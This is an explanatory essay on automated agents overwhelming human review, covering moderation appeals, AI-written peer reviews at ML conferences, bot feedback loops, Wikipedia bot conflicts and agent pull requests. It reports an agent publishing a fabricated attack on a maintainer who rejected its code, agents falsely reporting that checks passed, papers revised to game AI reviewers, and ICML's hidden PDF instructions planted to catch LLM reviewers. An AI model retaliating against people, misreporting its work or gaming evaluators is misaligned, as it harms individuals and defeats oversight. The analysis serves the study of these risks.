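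Unlike the webmail providers, Digg could not check voters against their past records. It had just reopened, so genuine users had accounts as new as the bots'.

Reports that bots overwhelmed Digg are accurate but incomplete, because the company gave other reasons too. Mezzell wrote that Digg had underestimated how loyal people were to their existing communities elsewhere. Digg's post about the layoffs, which the Daily Dot quotes, said that it had not found "the right product-market fit" and did not mention bots in that explanation. Mezzell gave no figures for genuine users or for the share of votes that came from bots, and a new social network can easily fail in two months without bots, so it is impossible to tell whether Digg would have survived without them. Mezzell also said that a smaller team would rebuild the site, with Rose returning full-time.

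### When agents write the appeals

An appeal is also a submission that somebody has to judge, and an agent can write one as easily as it writes a bug report. The Commission's total of 165 million counts all appeals together, whether people or agents wrote them, so it cannot show whether agents have already changed the pattern of appeals.

In the row of the million-removal example where 41,000 removals were mistakes, the staff heard 10,000 appeals and corrected 3,000 mistakes, because wronged users were ten times as likely to appeal as other users. If every user had an agent that appealed automatically, a million appeals would arrive, and the staff could still hear only 10,000. If they picked at random, they would correct about 410 mistakes, roughly a seventh as many as before. The reversal rate would drop from 30% to 4.1%. It would then match the true error rate, but a platform could present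 the drop as proof that its moderation had improved.

The effort of appealing has filtered out some weak appeals, much as the effort of writing a patch once limited weak submissions to maintainers. It has also unfairly discouraged people who are busy, write poorly in the platform's language or do not know the rules. An agent could help them. If agents read the rules first and appealed only when the platform seemed to be wrong, staff would receive better cases than they do now. But when an appeal takes no effort and carries no penalty, a sender gains by contesting every removal, however weak the case.

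Platforms would probably respond by screening appeals with agents of their own. In the EU, the DSA forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. An agent could still group similar cases, find the relevant rule and put the most likely mistakes at the top of the queue. It should not use the same model that removed the posts, because that model may repeat its original mistakes and put the appeals against them at the bottom.

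## Peer review when AI writes both papers and reviews

A platform can hire more people to hear appeals, but a scientific conference depends on unpaid researchers to review its papers. Many of these reviewers now use AI to write their reviews, just as many authors use it to write their papers.

### How a conference chooses papers

The leading machine-learning conferences judge full papers, and acceptance can count for as much as publication in a good journal. Three or four anonymous reviewers, who aren't told the authors' names, score each submission and list its strengths and weaknesses. The authors reply, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Some conferences require authors to review other papers, so more submissions bring more reviewers, though not always experienced ones.

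Peer review was unreliable long before AI was involved. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). A paper that the first committee rejected had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted by the second (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, *Review Arcade*, 2026). In the sender's condition, *p* is therefore well above zero even for many papers that have already been rejected once. If an agent can write papers with little effort, it can be worthwhile to submit several ordinary ones in the hope that one is accepted.

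### More papers, and more AI in the reviews

Submissions to ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues' *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). ICLR, a similar conference, received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and, according to its *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, 19,525 for 2026. Submissions to AAAI, which covers all of AI, rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 over the same period. AAAI needed over 28,000 people to handle them, nearly three times as many as the year before.

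AI probably explains only part of this growth. ICLR submissions had already grown by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, when models were much worse at writing papers, so the 68% rise for 2026 is not a sharp break from the earlier trend.

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 61% of ICLR 2026 papers as mostly human-written and found that 9% were more than half AI text. These figures come from a detector that Pangram sells. Pangram's detector also gave an AI score of 100% to 273 of the 969 submissions to the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track. According to NeurIPS's *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, this score means the detector found AI text in every stretch of the paper, not necessarily that AI wrote every word.

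AI was more common in the reviews. Emi estimates that AI wrote 15,899 (21%) of ICLR 2026's reviews entirely and had some part in more than half. To check for false alarms, Pangram ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022. It wrongly labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. At those rates, the detector would have flagged about 100 of the roughly 76,000 reviews from 2026 if people had written them all without AI.

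But the 2022 reviews cannot show how the detector classifies a review by someone who read the paper, formed an opinion and asked a model to tidy up the prose. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews that AI had only polished as AI-written. The 21% is probably a fair estimate of how many reviews AI worded, but the share of reviewers who also let AI judge the paper may be lower.

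### Banning AI and catching those who use it

In 2026, ICML tried two rules on reviewers' use of language models. One banned it, and the other let reviewers use models to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers randomly assigned a rule to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either.

In a sample of reviews, Pangram's detector classed 48% of those written under a ban on language models as human-written, compared with 35% of those written under a looser rule. The ban evidently changed some reviewers' behaviour, but about half of the reviews under it still seemed to involve AI. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Some of the gap between the detector's results and the survey may come from reviewers who would not admit it, and some from grammar checkers,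 which the ban allowed.

The trial gives good evidence that the choice of rule had little effect on scores. For 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average difference was 0.002 points on a six-point scale. The evidence about AI reviews themselves is weaker, because the rule seems to have changed how only about 13 in 100 reviews were written. If AI had raised the score in each of those by half a point, the average difference would have been 0.06 points, which is within the trial's margin of error.

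ICML also hid instructions in the PDF of every paper under the ban, telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. The check flagged 1.5% of those reviews, and ICML rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the rule. It made almost no false accusations but missed most of the offenders, as a content filter with a very high threshold would.

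ICLR let authors and reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result (*ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*). ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told the area chair when both classified it as entirely AI-generated. The area chair could treat this as one sign of a poor review.

ICLR checked papers for references to publications that do not exist, much as Wikipedia's editors do. The automated check raised many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper before ICLR could reject it. Authors could also appeal.

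### An agent that coaches reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) tested a more modest use of AI at ICLR 2025, an agent that read a review an hour after the reviewer posted it and privately suggested improvements. The agent looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, and it was not supposed to add its own criticisms. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

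The trial randomly divided papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. That put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent posted feedback on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs.

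Those 100 pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the agent's suggestions, so the 89% is a best case. Longer reviews also tend to look better. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention a NeurIPS experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

The agent cost about 50 cents per review but did not reduce anyone's work. Reviewers wrote more, and authors' replies were 6% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

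### An AI review for every paper

AAAI went further for its 2026 conference and gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The reviews were clearly labelled as AI-generated and gave no score, and at least two people also reviewed every paper.

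In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for finding technical errors. The AI reviews did worse on the other three measures because they dwelt more on minor issues, made more technical errors and gave slightly more unhelpful advice. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. But respondents knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews, so people with strong opinions may have had too much influence on the result.

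Biswas and colleagues also had a model insert 783 errors into published papers. A single prompt caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. The system caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. Human reviewers miss a lot too. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw, though a different flaw might have been easier to spot.

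In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) objects that authors who submitted to AAAI did not have to answer the AI review. In a normal review cycle, authors must respond to every point. Li has seen AI produce more than 30 bullet points about a single paper, and found no study of how AI reviews affect such a cycle.

When a review costs a dollar, the cost asymmetry reverses, and the author has to do more work than the reviewer. If each of 30 points takes an hour to answer, one review takes up most of a working week. The author may well hand the job to an agent, and then the area chair has to read both agents' text. Limiting the number of points would help. Kim, Yoon and colleagues told their AI reviewers to make at most five.

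### Revising until the score rises

An author who expects an AI reviewer can ask a similar model for a review, revise the paper and ask again. Nobody else sees the rejected drafts, so a low score does the author no harm. Some changes may improve the paper, such as running a missing experiment. Others may only raise the model's score. Hatzel and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

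They tested this on 984 papers submitted to language-technology conferences. A small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper, edited it in response and reviewed it again, for ten rounds. In one version, the model could make only superficial edits, while in another it could make any change that might get the paper accepted, including inventing results. As a baseline, the model also scored the unedited papers repeatedly.

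| What happened over ten rounds | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new scores | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Superficial edits | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Any edits, including invented results | 28% | 36% | 36% |

After superficial editing, 36% of papers gained, but 27% gained with no editing because the model's scores are so noisy. The editing had a real but small effect. Permission to cheat did not help any further, perhaps because the model mostly added detail about methods and rarely made up evidence.

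Stronger models may be better at rewriting papers to raise their AI review scores. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had two of OpenAI's models rewrite 60 ICLR papers once each under several prompts. Three AI reviewers each raised their scores more often than they lowered them, and the rewritten papers became more alike. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and regard it as gaming. Hatzel and colleagues reply that the rewriting prompt did not rule out substantial changes, so some of the papers may really have improved.

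The best evidence of real improvement comes from *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer. The reviewer's average score for 30 papers rose from 5.37 for the initial versions to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the average even if the papers don't improve, so the size of that gain is doubtful. But a second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never received, also scored the papers higher as they were revised. The system is therefore less likely to have merely learned one model's quirks, though the two AI reviewers may have the same biases.

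*HLER* (2026) describes agents that write economics papers and revise them for an AI reviewer. Over 12 runs, clarity rose by 2.1 points out of ten and the credibility of the methods by 1.4, but novelty by only 0.3. Readers benefit from clearer papers and extra checks, but a conference that selects on the total score will accept more papers that are well presented and no more original. If every author revises this way, scores will also bunch together near the top, and authors will have to do so to keep their rank.

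Researchers could separate improvement from gaming by asking human experts to compare the original and revised papers without knowing which is which. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study.

Some authors have also tried to influence AI reviewers through their manuscripts, and such tools are easy to fool, according to Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026). At AAAI, the AI review gave no score and people made every decision, which limits what an author could gain by fooling the AI reviewer.

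### Do AI judges prefer AI writing?

If AI reviewers simply prefer AI prose, an author who writes without AI is at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues' *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes experiments in which language models chose between human-written and AI-written texts about products and research papers, and mostly chose the AI text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, wrote the AI texts. The models choosing between them may have preferred the AI style, or the AI texts may have been better.

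Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same bias in more than 125,000 pairings of papers and reviews from real conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate which texts had AI help. The average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, out of ten, seem at first to confirm it:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
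| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores to all papers, but they seem to have given AI-assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. However, the AI-assisted papers differed in quality from the others. When Sharma and colleagues compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper, the extra shrank to about 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Among accepted papers, they found no clear sign of it. Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers, whoever wrote them, and that a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

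So the apparent favouritism was mostly leniency, which is less of a problem for human authors than for conferences. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. A conference can't recover a ranking from scores that barely differ, though it could correct for a reviewer who always scored papers a point too high.

Some models are far more lenient than others. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted reviews containing phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". These phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by humans.

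A cleaner way to isolate style is to change only the wording, as King and Worthington (2026) did with reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared 134 reviews by well-paid experts with reviews of the same papers by Claude Opus 4.8, using GPT-5.5 as the main judge. To check whether GPT-5.5 simply favored AI prose, they also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They still concluded that the AI reviews were better on every measure. Former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews, without knowing which reviews were which. Li is not persuaded, because AI models make similar judgments and the editors had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would.

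### Better reviews but fewer opinions

King and Worthington found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used scientists rather than AI as judges. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers, nearly all from *Nature Communications*. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised.

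In this study, though, the AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best human reviewer. They often misunderstood a subfield's conventions or lost track of material in long supplements. The limit of five points probably helped the AI reviewers' average, since human reviewers made almost nine points each, including minor ones. Even so, the results make it hard to dismiss AI reviews as filler.

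Consistency is a weaker argument for AI reviewers than it sounds. Human reviewers disagree a great deal, but the open models that Hatzel and colleagues tested were also inconsistent. Three runs of the same model with the same prompt produced differing scores for 40.5% of papers. Consistent scores can also be useless, as when a reviewer gives every paper a 6.

The strongest argument against relying on AI is that a conference would lose independent opinions. In the ratings by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. Suppose a human reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a serious flaw and an AI reviewer has a 64% chance, the rate at which AAAI's system caught planted errors. Three people working independently would catch the flaw 78% of the time, while three copies of the AI that all miss the same things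 would catch it only 64% of the time. One AI and two people would catch it 87% of the time if all three miss flaws independently.

Real AI reviewers differ from one another, so a panel of different models would do somewhat better than 64%. But the 87% figure holds only if the two people write their own reviews. If both paste in the output of the same AI without saying so, the chance of catching the flaw falls back to 64%, and the area chair sees three reviewers who appear to agree.

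## What happens when automated senders and receivers meet

When senders and receivers both use agents, each agent's output becomes the other's input. This can go badly wrong even if nobody means any harm, as it did with two booksellers on Amazon in 2011.

### The $23 million book

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a colleague tried to buy a standard work on fruit-fly development and found two new copies, each priced at more than a million dollars. The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were evidently letting software set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to 1.268, so prices rose by about 27% a round. Starting from the first price Eisen saw for profnath's copy, $1,730,045.91, these rules give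 a price of $3,536,674 for bordeebook's copy two rounds later, within $2 of the $3,536,675.57 that Amazon showed.

Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its good customer ratings to attract an order, which it would fill by buying the book elsewhere. If the other seller's price had stayed at $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06. But when each program sets its price as a multiple of the other's, prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17% would halve the price in about 200 rounds.

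The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's copy dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97. A price rising 27% a day would return from that level to $23 million in about seven weeks. An upper limit in either program would have stopped the climb.

The same arithmetic applies to code review. Suppose a reviewing agent makes ten comments, the sender's agent changes the code to address each one, and each change draws 0.8 new comments on average. The exchange ends after about 50 comments. If each change draws 1.1 new comments instead, the tenth round has 24 comments and the exchange never ends. A limit on the number of rounds prevents this, much as Astro's agents give up on some problems after two attempts.

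Patches can also create the need for more patches. Lamb describes a series of pull requests from different authors that added special cases to the part of DataFusion that plans queries nested inside other queries. Each patch introduced several bugs that produced wrong results, which gave the next sender something to fix. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began working on a design that would handle the general case.

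### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia has the longest public record of automated systems working on the same material. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, compared with three times for the average human. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, typically about a month apart.

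Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even well-meant bots can end up in continuous disagreement. They noted, however, that bots edit Wikipedia far more than people do, and that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe this disagreement ended after 2013, when Wikipedia began to keep those links in a central database.

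Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined why bots reverted each other's edits. For example, an editor renamed the article "Japan–United States relations" by adding spaces around the dash. Older versions of the title now redirected readers to a page that redirected them again, so a bot pointed one of them directly to the article. Months later, another editor removed the spaces, and a different bot changed the redirect back. Both bots were running the same code to do the same job, although in the database the second bot appears to be undoing the first one's work.

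Of 561,936 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia, 93.9% were not reverted in return. On the English edition, about 94% were routine work on redirects or on links between languages. Geiger and Halfaker identified only 1.39% of the English reverts, about 3,400, as real fights, though they may have missed some. Both had volunteered for Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it, which may have made them sympathetic to Wikipedia's way of overseeing bots. But they published their data and code, and their account of individual cases is convincing. Newcomb and Mangane later studied four bots in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* and found malfunctions but no conflict.

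The real conflicts between bots were minor and pointless. In one, Mathbot rebuilt lists of mathematics articles every day and wrote its links in a needlessly long form. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot's next update put the long form back. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, until somebody told the developer, who fixed it.

In July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references with dead links instead of adding archived copies to them. AnomieBOT restored the deleted text and CyberBot II deleted it again, which led to 396 reverts across 15 pages. CyberBot II's edit summaries still described the deletions as rescued sources, so anyone who read only the summaries would have thought the bot was working properly.

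A maintainer therefore can't assume that two agents exchanging messages are in conflict. A sender's agent and a testing agent might go through ten versions of a patch because each one is better than the last. Code that keeps returning to an earlier state is more worrying, and software can detect this with little computation.

Wikipedia also had an advantage that most open-source projects lack. Its bots need approval for each task, they run from labelled accounts, and an administrator can block one that misbehaves. When CyberBot II went wrong, people knew whom to tell, and its developer switched it off. On GitHub, it may be impossible to find the person running an agent.

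### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, they have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, their goals differ but overlap, and they reach a result that could have been better for one side without being worse for the other. In collusion, they cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

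Wikipedia's bot fights are miscoordination, since all the developers wanted correct articles. Many duplicate pull requests are too. If three people tell their agents to fix the same bug, they all want the same result, but two of the patches are wasted and the maintainer has to compare all three.

Hammond and colleagues used simulated driving to show how easily agents can miscoordinate. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. Another model described each scene to the two drivers. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in two of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31. The models are very old and the researchers built in the clash, so the 77.5% failure rate is weak evidence about agents in general. But a capable coding agent that has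 learned one project's habits could run into the same trouble on another project.

The booksellers are an example of conflict. Each wanted the sale for itself, but both would have preferred a price that somebody might pay. Neither could have profited from a price of $23 million, although the case can look like collusion because prices rose together, as they would in a cartel.

Agent floods can produce conflict of the same kind. If senders pay for more attempts and a project pays for more screening, but the project merges the same patches as before, both sides would have been better off if neither had spent the extra money. An attacker who wants to plant malicious code doesn't fit the definition, because no outcome suits both the attacker and the maintainer.

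Collusion fits least well. It would apply if a reviewing agent and a sender's agent worked together to get bad code past the maintainer. Two agents that miss the same mistake because they run on the same model are not colluding. Hammond and colleagues treat such correlated failures, which may be more common than collusion, as a separate problem.

Loops between models do not always escalate. Hatzel and colleagues ran ten rounds of AI review and superficial editing, which had only a small effect on papers' scores.

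### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In the best-known clash between an agent and a receiver, the receiver was a person. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun sent Matplotlib a pull request. According to Willison (2026), it addressed an issue about a possible minor speedup, which the project had labelled a "Good first issue". Scientific Python explains in its advice on AI contributions that such issues exist to teach newcomers. A maintainer who only wanted the fix could have asked an agent for it.

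In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that closing the agent's pull request was routine, since Matplotlib's policy required a human who could show that they understood the change. The agent then looked up his past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, prejudice and fear of competition. The post presented invented details as fact, and the agent linked to it from the pull request's discussion. The agent later apologised but kept sending code to other projects.

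The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, check for replies, respond to comments and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually told it to answer without asking them. They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, but did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

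The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not back down. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Somewhat like the two pricing rules, the instructions to blog, reply to comments and stand firm are each fairly ordinary, but together they gave the agent a reason to argue with a rejection and a public place to do it.

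Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed the attack at 20%, and that a person posing as an agent wrote it at 5%. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break, and it produced its posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. However, nobody can verify an anonymous operator's story, and the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any point. Shambaugh's odds are a judgement, not a calculation, but they seem reasonable.

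Shambaugh argues that the cause hardly matters to the victim, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. A false post can also mislead other automated systems, and he wondered how an employer's chatbot would interpret it. According to Shambaugh, a journalist who covered the story used AI that fabricated quotations, so the errors had already begun to spread.

This is one incident, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier one like it. Agents have had many pull requests rejected without attacking anyone. But even a small risk of public abuse gives volunteers another reason to stop reviewing, or to let a screening agent do the rejecting. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He could not have shut it down himself, and neither could any AI company, because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

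### Approving what a machine has approved

Maintainers can also become part of an automated loop by trusting it too much. Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly because an agent approved them, and that the code is getting worse as a result. He now looks through approved pull requests before anyone merges them. One had more than 1,200 lines of changes, including tests. After several revisions, the project merged a version with 191 lines of changes that showed clearly what had changed. Another shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb asked its author to read the comments in the code and rewrite them in their own words.

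People can stop checking an agent's work as the agent becomes more accurate. Suppose an agent approves 100 changes, of which five are bad, and a maintainer who spends half an hour on each change finds four of the five. The maintainer has spent 12.5 hours for each bad change found. If a better agent lets through only one bad change in 100, that rises to more than 60 hours, and the maintainer may reasonably stop checking. But if the better agent approves 1,000 changes in the same period, ten of them are bad, twice as many as before.

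The agent's track record may then become misleading. If maintainers approve whatever the agent approves, their constant agreement will look like a reason to trust it further. A project can avoid this by having someone review a random sample of changes without first seeing the agent's verdict.

The figures on unreviewed code come mostly from companies. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and the median review took about five times as long. Agents reviewed 25% of pull requests, up from none in Faros's previous dataset. Agents opened fewer than 1%, counting only those that an agent wrote and submitted without a person starting the process.

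Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, finds the rise in unreviewed merges the hardest of these results to dismiss, because reviewers fell behind without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. That is plausible, but the 31.3% figure may overstate the change. If it measures the number of unreviewed merges rather than their share, part of the increase comes from the 16.2% rise in merges per developer, and the unreviewed share rose by about 13%. Treude and Baltes add that some developers now review changes in a conversation with an agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request. Faros could count these changes as unreviewed even if somebody had read every line.

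The comparison also cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes at those companies over the two years. Faros sells tools that measure engineering teams, so alarming results help its business. If Faros counts an agent's comments as a review, the 31.3% figure leaves out the problem Lamb describes.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* checked directly for human reviewers. Of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars from users, 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The samples are small, and some developers probably read their own agent's work before merging it. However, a typical Codex merge took 11 minutes, which leaves little time for reading.

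### Rules that agents can read

Agents can also make a maintainer's work easier, because many of them follow written instructions that people tend to skip. AutoGPT's maintainers first tried better guidelines and a wiki about working with the project. According to GitHub, this changed nothing, because agents did not look for documentation. The maintainers then put instructions in the folders where agents were already working, and this worked. They began with files named for Claude, found that Copilot and Codex ignored them, and moved the rules to AGENTS.md, a standard filename that several tools recognise.

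The AutoGPT team also warned agents that it would automatically close any pull request that did not follow its template. The team built software to do this but never needed to run it, because the agents started filling in the template. Nicholas Tindle now takes a badly completed template as a sign that the sender is probably a person, and is kinder to them. More instructions did not always help. When the team scattered instruction files throughout the project, agents paid attention to rules irrelevant to their task.

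Another maintainer, who runs a popular list of servers that give AI systems access to tools, tested whether agents would identify themselves (Glama, *Open Source Has a Bot Problem*, 2026). The maintainer added a note to the contribution guidelines promising automated agents faster treatment if they put three robot emojis in the title. Over the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests carried the emojis. The maintainer thought another eight also came from agents, which would mean that about 72% of the agents followed the note.

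That is a high rate for a short note in a file. The note worked much like the instructions ICML hid in its papers. But some of the agents that sent work to the list also reported that checks had passed when they had not, so an agent may follow a rule about its title and still give false information about its work.

Requests for disclosure are common, but their effects are less clear. Treude and Baltes report that the Linux kernel and the compiler project LLVM ask contributors to label AI-assisted work, and that Rust allows AI-written changes only if they are disclosed and meet several other conditions. LLVM says that its labels are meant to help reviewers. Treude and Baltes found no measurements that tested whether this or any other new practice improves review. Few of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied included a disclosure of AI use at the start, but this does not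 show how many senders would have disclosed it without a request.

Neither AutoGPT nor Glama had a comparison group. AutoGPT's agents may have improved partly because newer models arrived, and Glama's test covered only one day at one project. Several projects could get better evidence by posting an instruction file in randomly chosen weeks and comparing what agents sent with and without it. They would need to check the work itself, since an agent can tick a box without doing what it describes.

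Some agents never see the rules. A template normally appears when someone opens a pull request in a browser, but an agent working from the command line can skip it. The agent that attacked Shambaugh submitted code despite Matplotlib's policy. Shambaugh wrote his reply in that discussion mostly for future agents that might read the page, to teach them how to contribute usefully. DataFusion has also asked that agents open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, but its number of open pull requests is still climbing.

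Posted rules should work best against miscoordination. An agent that wants its patch accepted has good reason to run the right tests or use the right format once it knows what they are. It has much less reason to obey a rule against submitting at all, because its operator has told it to submit. A rule that asks agents to label themselves falls between these two cases. Agents will comply if the label improves their chances of acceptance or doesn't affect them, but operators can tell them to stop if it lowers those chances.

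Glama's maintainer promised faster treatment in the note, but used the missing emojis to find human submissions and look at those first. This was a clever way to sort one day's queue, but it penalized agents that labelled themselves honestly, as curl's disclosure form and Godot's ban had penalized honest people. Once operators find out, they can instruct their agents to omit the emojis. Maintainers who want honest labels will probably have to review labelled submissions at least as fairly as unlabelled ones.

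## Limits, fees, trust lists and closed doors

A label on a submission is only as reliable as the sender, but GitHub can count an account's open pull requests no matter what the sender writes in them. This is a large reason receivers have moved from judging the work to restricting the people who send it. A rule about who may submit, or how much, takes almost no effort to apply, and better models don't weaken it because it doesn't depend on telling good text from bad. Email providers did the same when they blacklisted servers without reading the messages. But such a rule turns away good work along with bad, because it is applied without anyone looking at the work.

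### Caps on open pull requests

Since June 2026, GitHub has let maintainers limit how many pull requests each person without permission to change the project's code may have open at once. People who reach the limit can't open another request until they close one or a maintainer deals with one. Requests that a person's agent opens count towards that person's limit, but drafts do not, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Organisations can now set a limit for all their projects in one place, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*.

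GitHub expects that limiting people to a few open requests will make them choose their best work. Nicholas Tindle says the limit has helped AutoGPT's team want to review again, because they know nobody has just opened five or ten bad requests. Keen users were already sending Homebrew, a tool for installing software, many near-identical requests before AI made the problem worse. These are impressions from satisfied users, and GitHub gives no figures for queue length before and after the limit. Still, a limit that makes volunteers more willing to review is useful even if it doesn't shorten the queue.

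The limit covers requests that are open at the same time, not requests per month, so it most restricts contributors whose work maintainers take longest to consider, unless maintainers exempt them. Suppose a project allows three open requests. If maintainers reject a careless sender's requests within six hours, which was typical in Raskin and colleagues' sample of slop, that sender can submit 12 a day. A careful contributor whose requests each wait three weeks for a review can submit only one a week.

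Senders can also get round the limit by opening a second account, as people banned by curl could, or by filing issues instead, though GitHub is developing a limit on those too. Others can spread their pull requests over many projects. Lamb found several accounts that had sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days. An account with three open in each of 20 projects would have 60 open in total. GitHub concedes that a limit in one project doesn't prevent this and says it is exploring controls that would work across projects.

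It also plans to exempt some people from the limit automatically, based on signs such as account age or an earlier merged request. Anyone can get an old account by waiting, as email spammers did with sleeper accounts.

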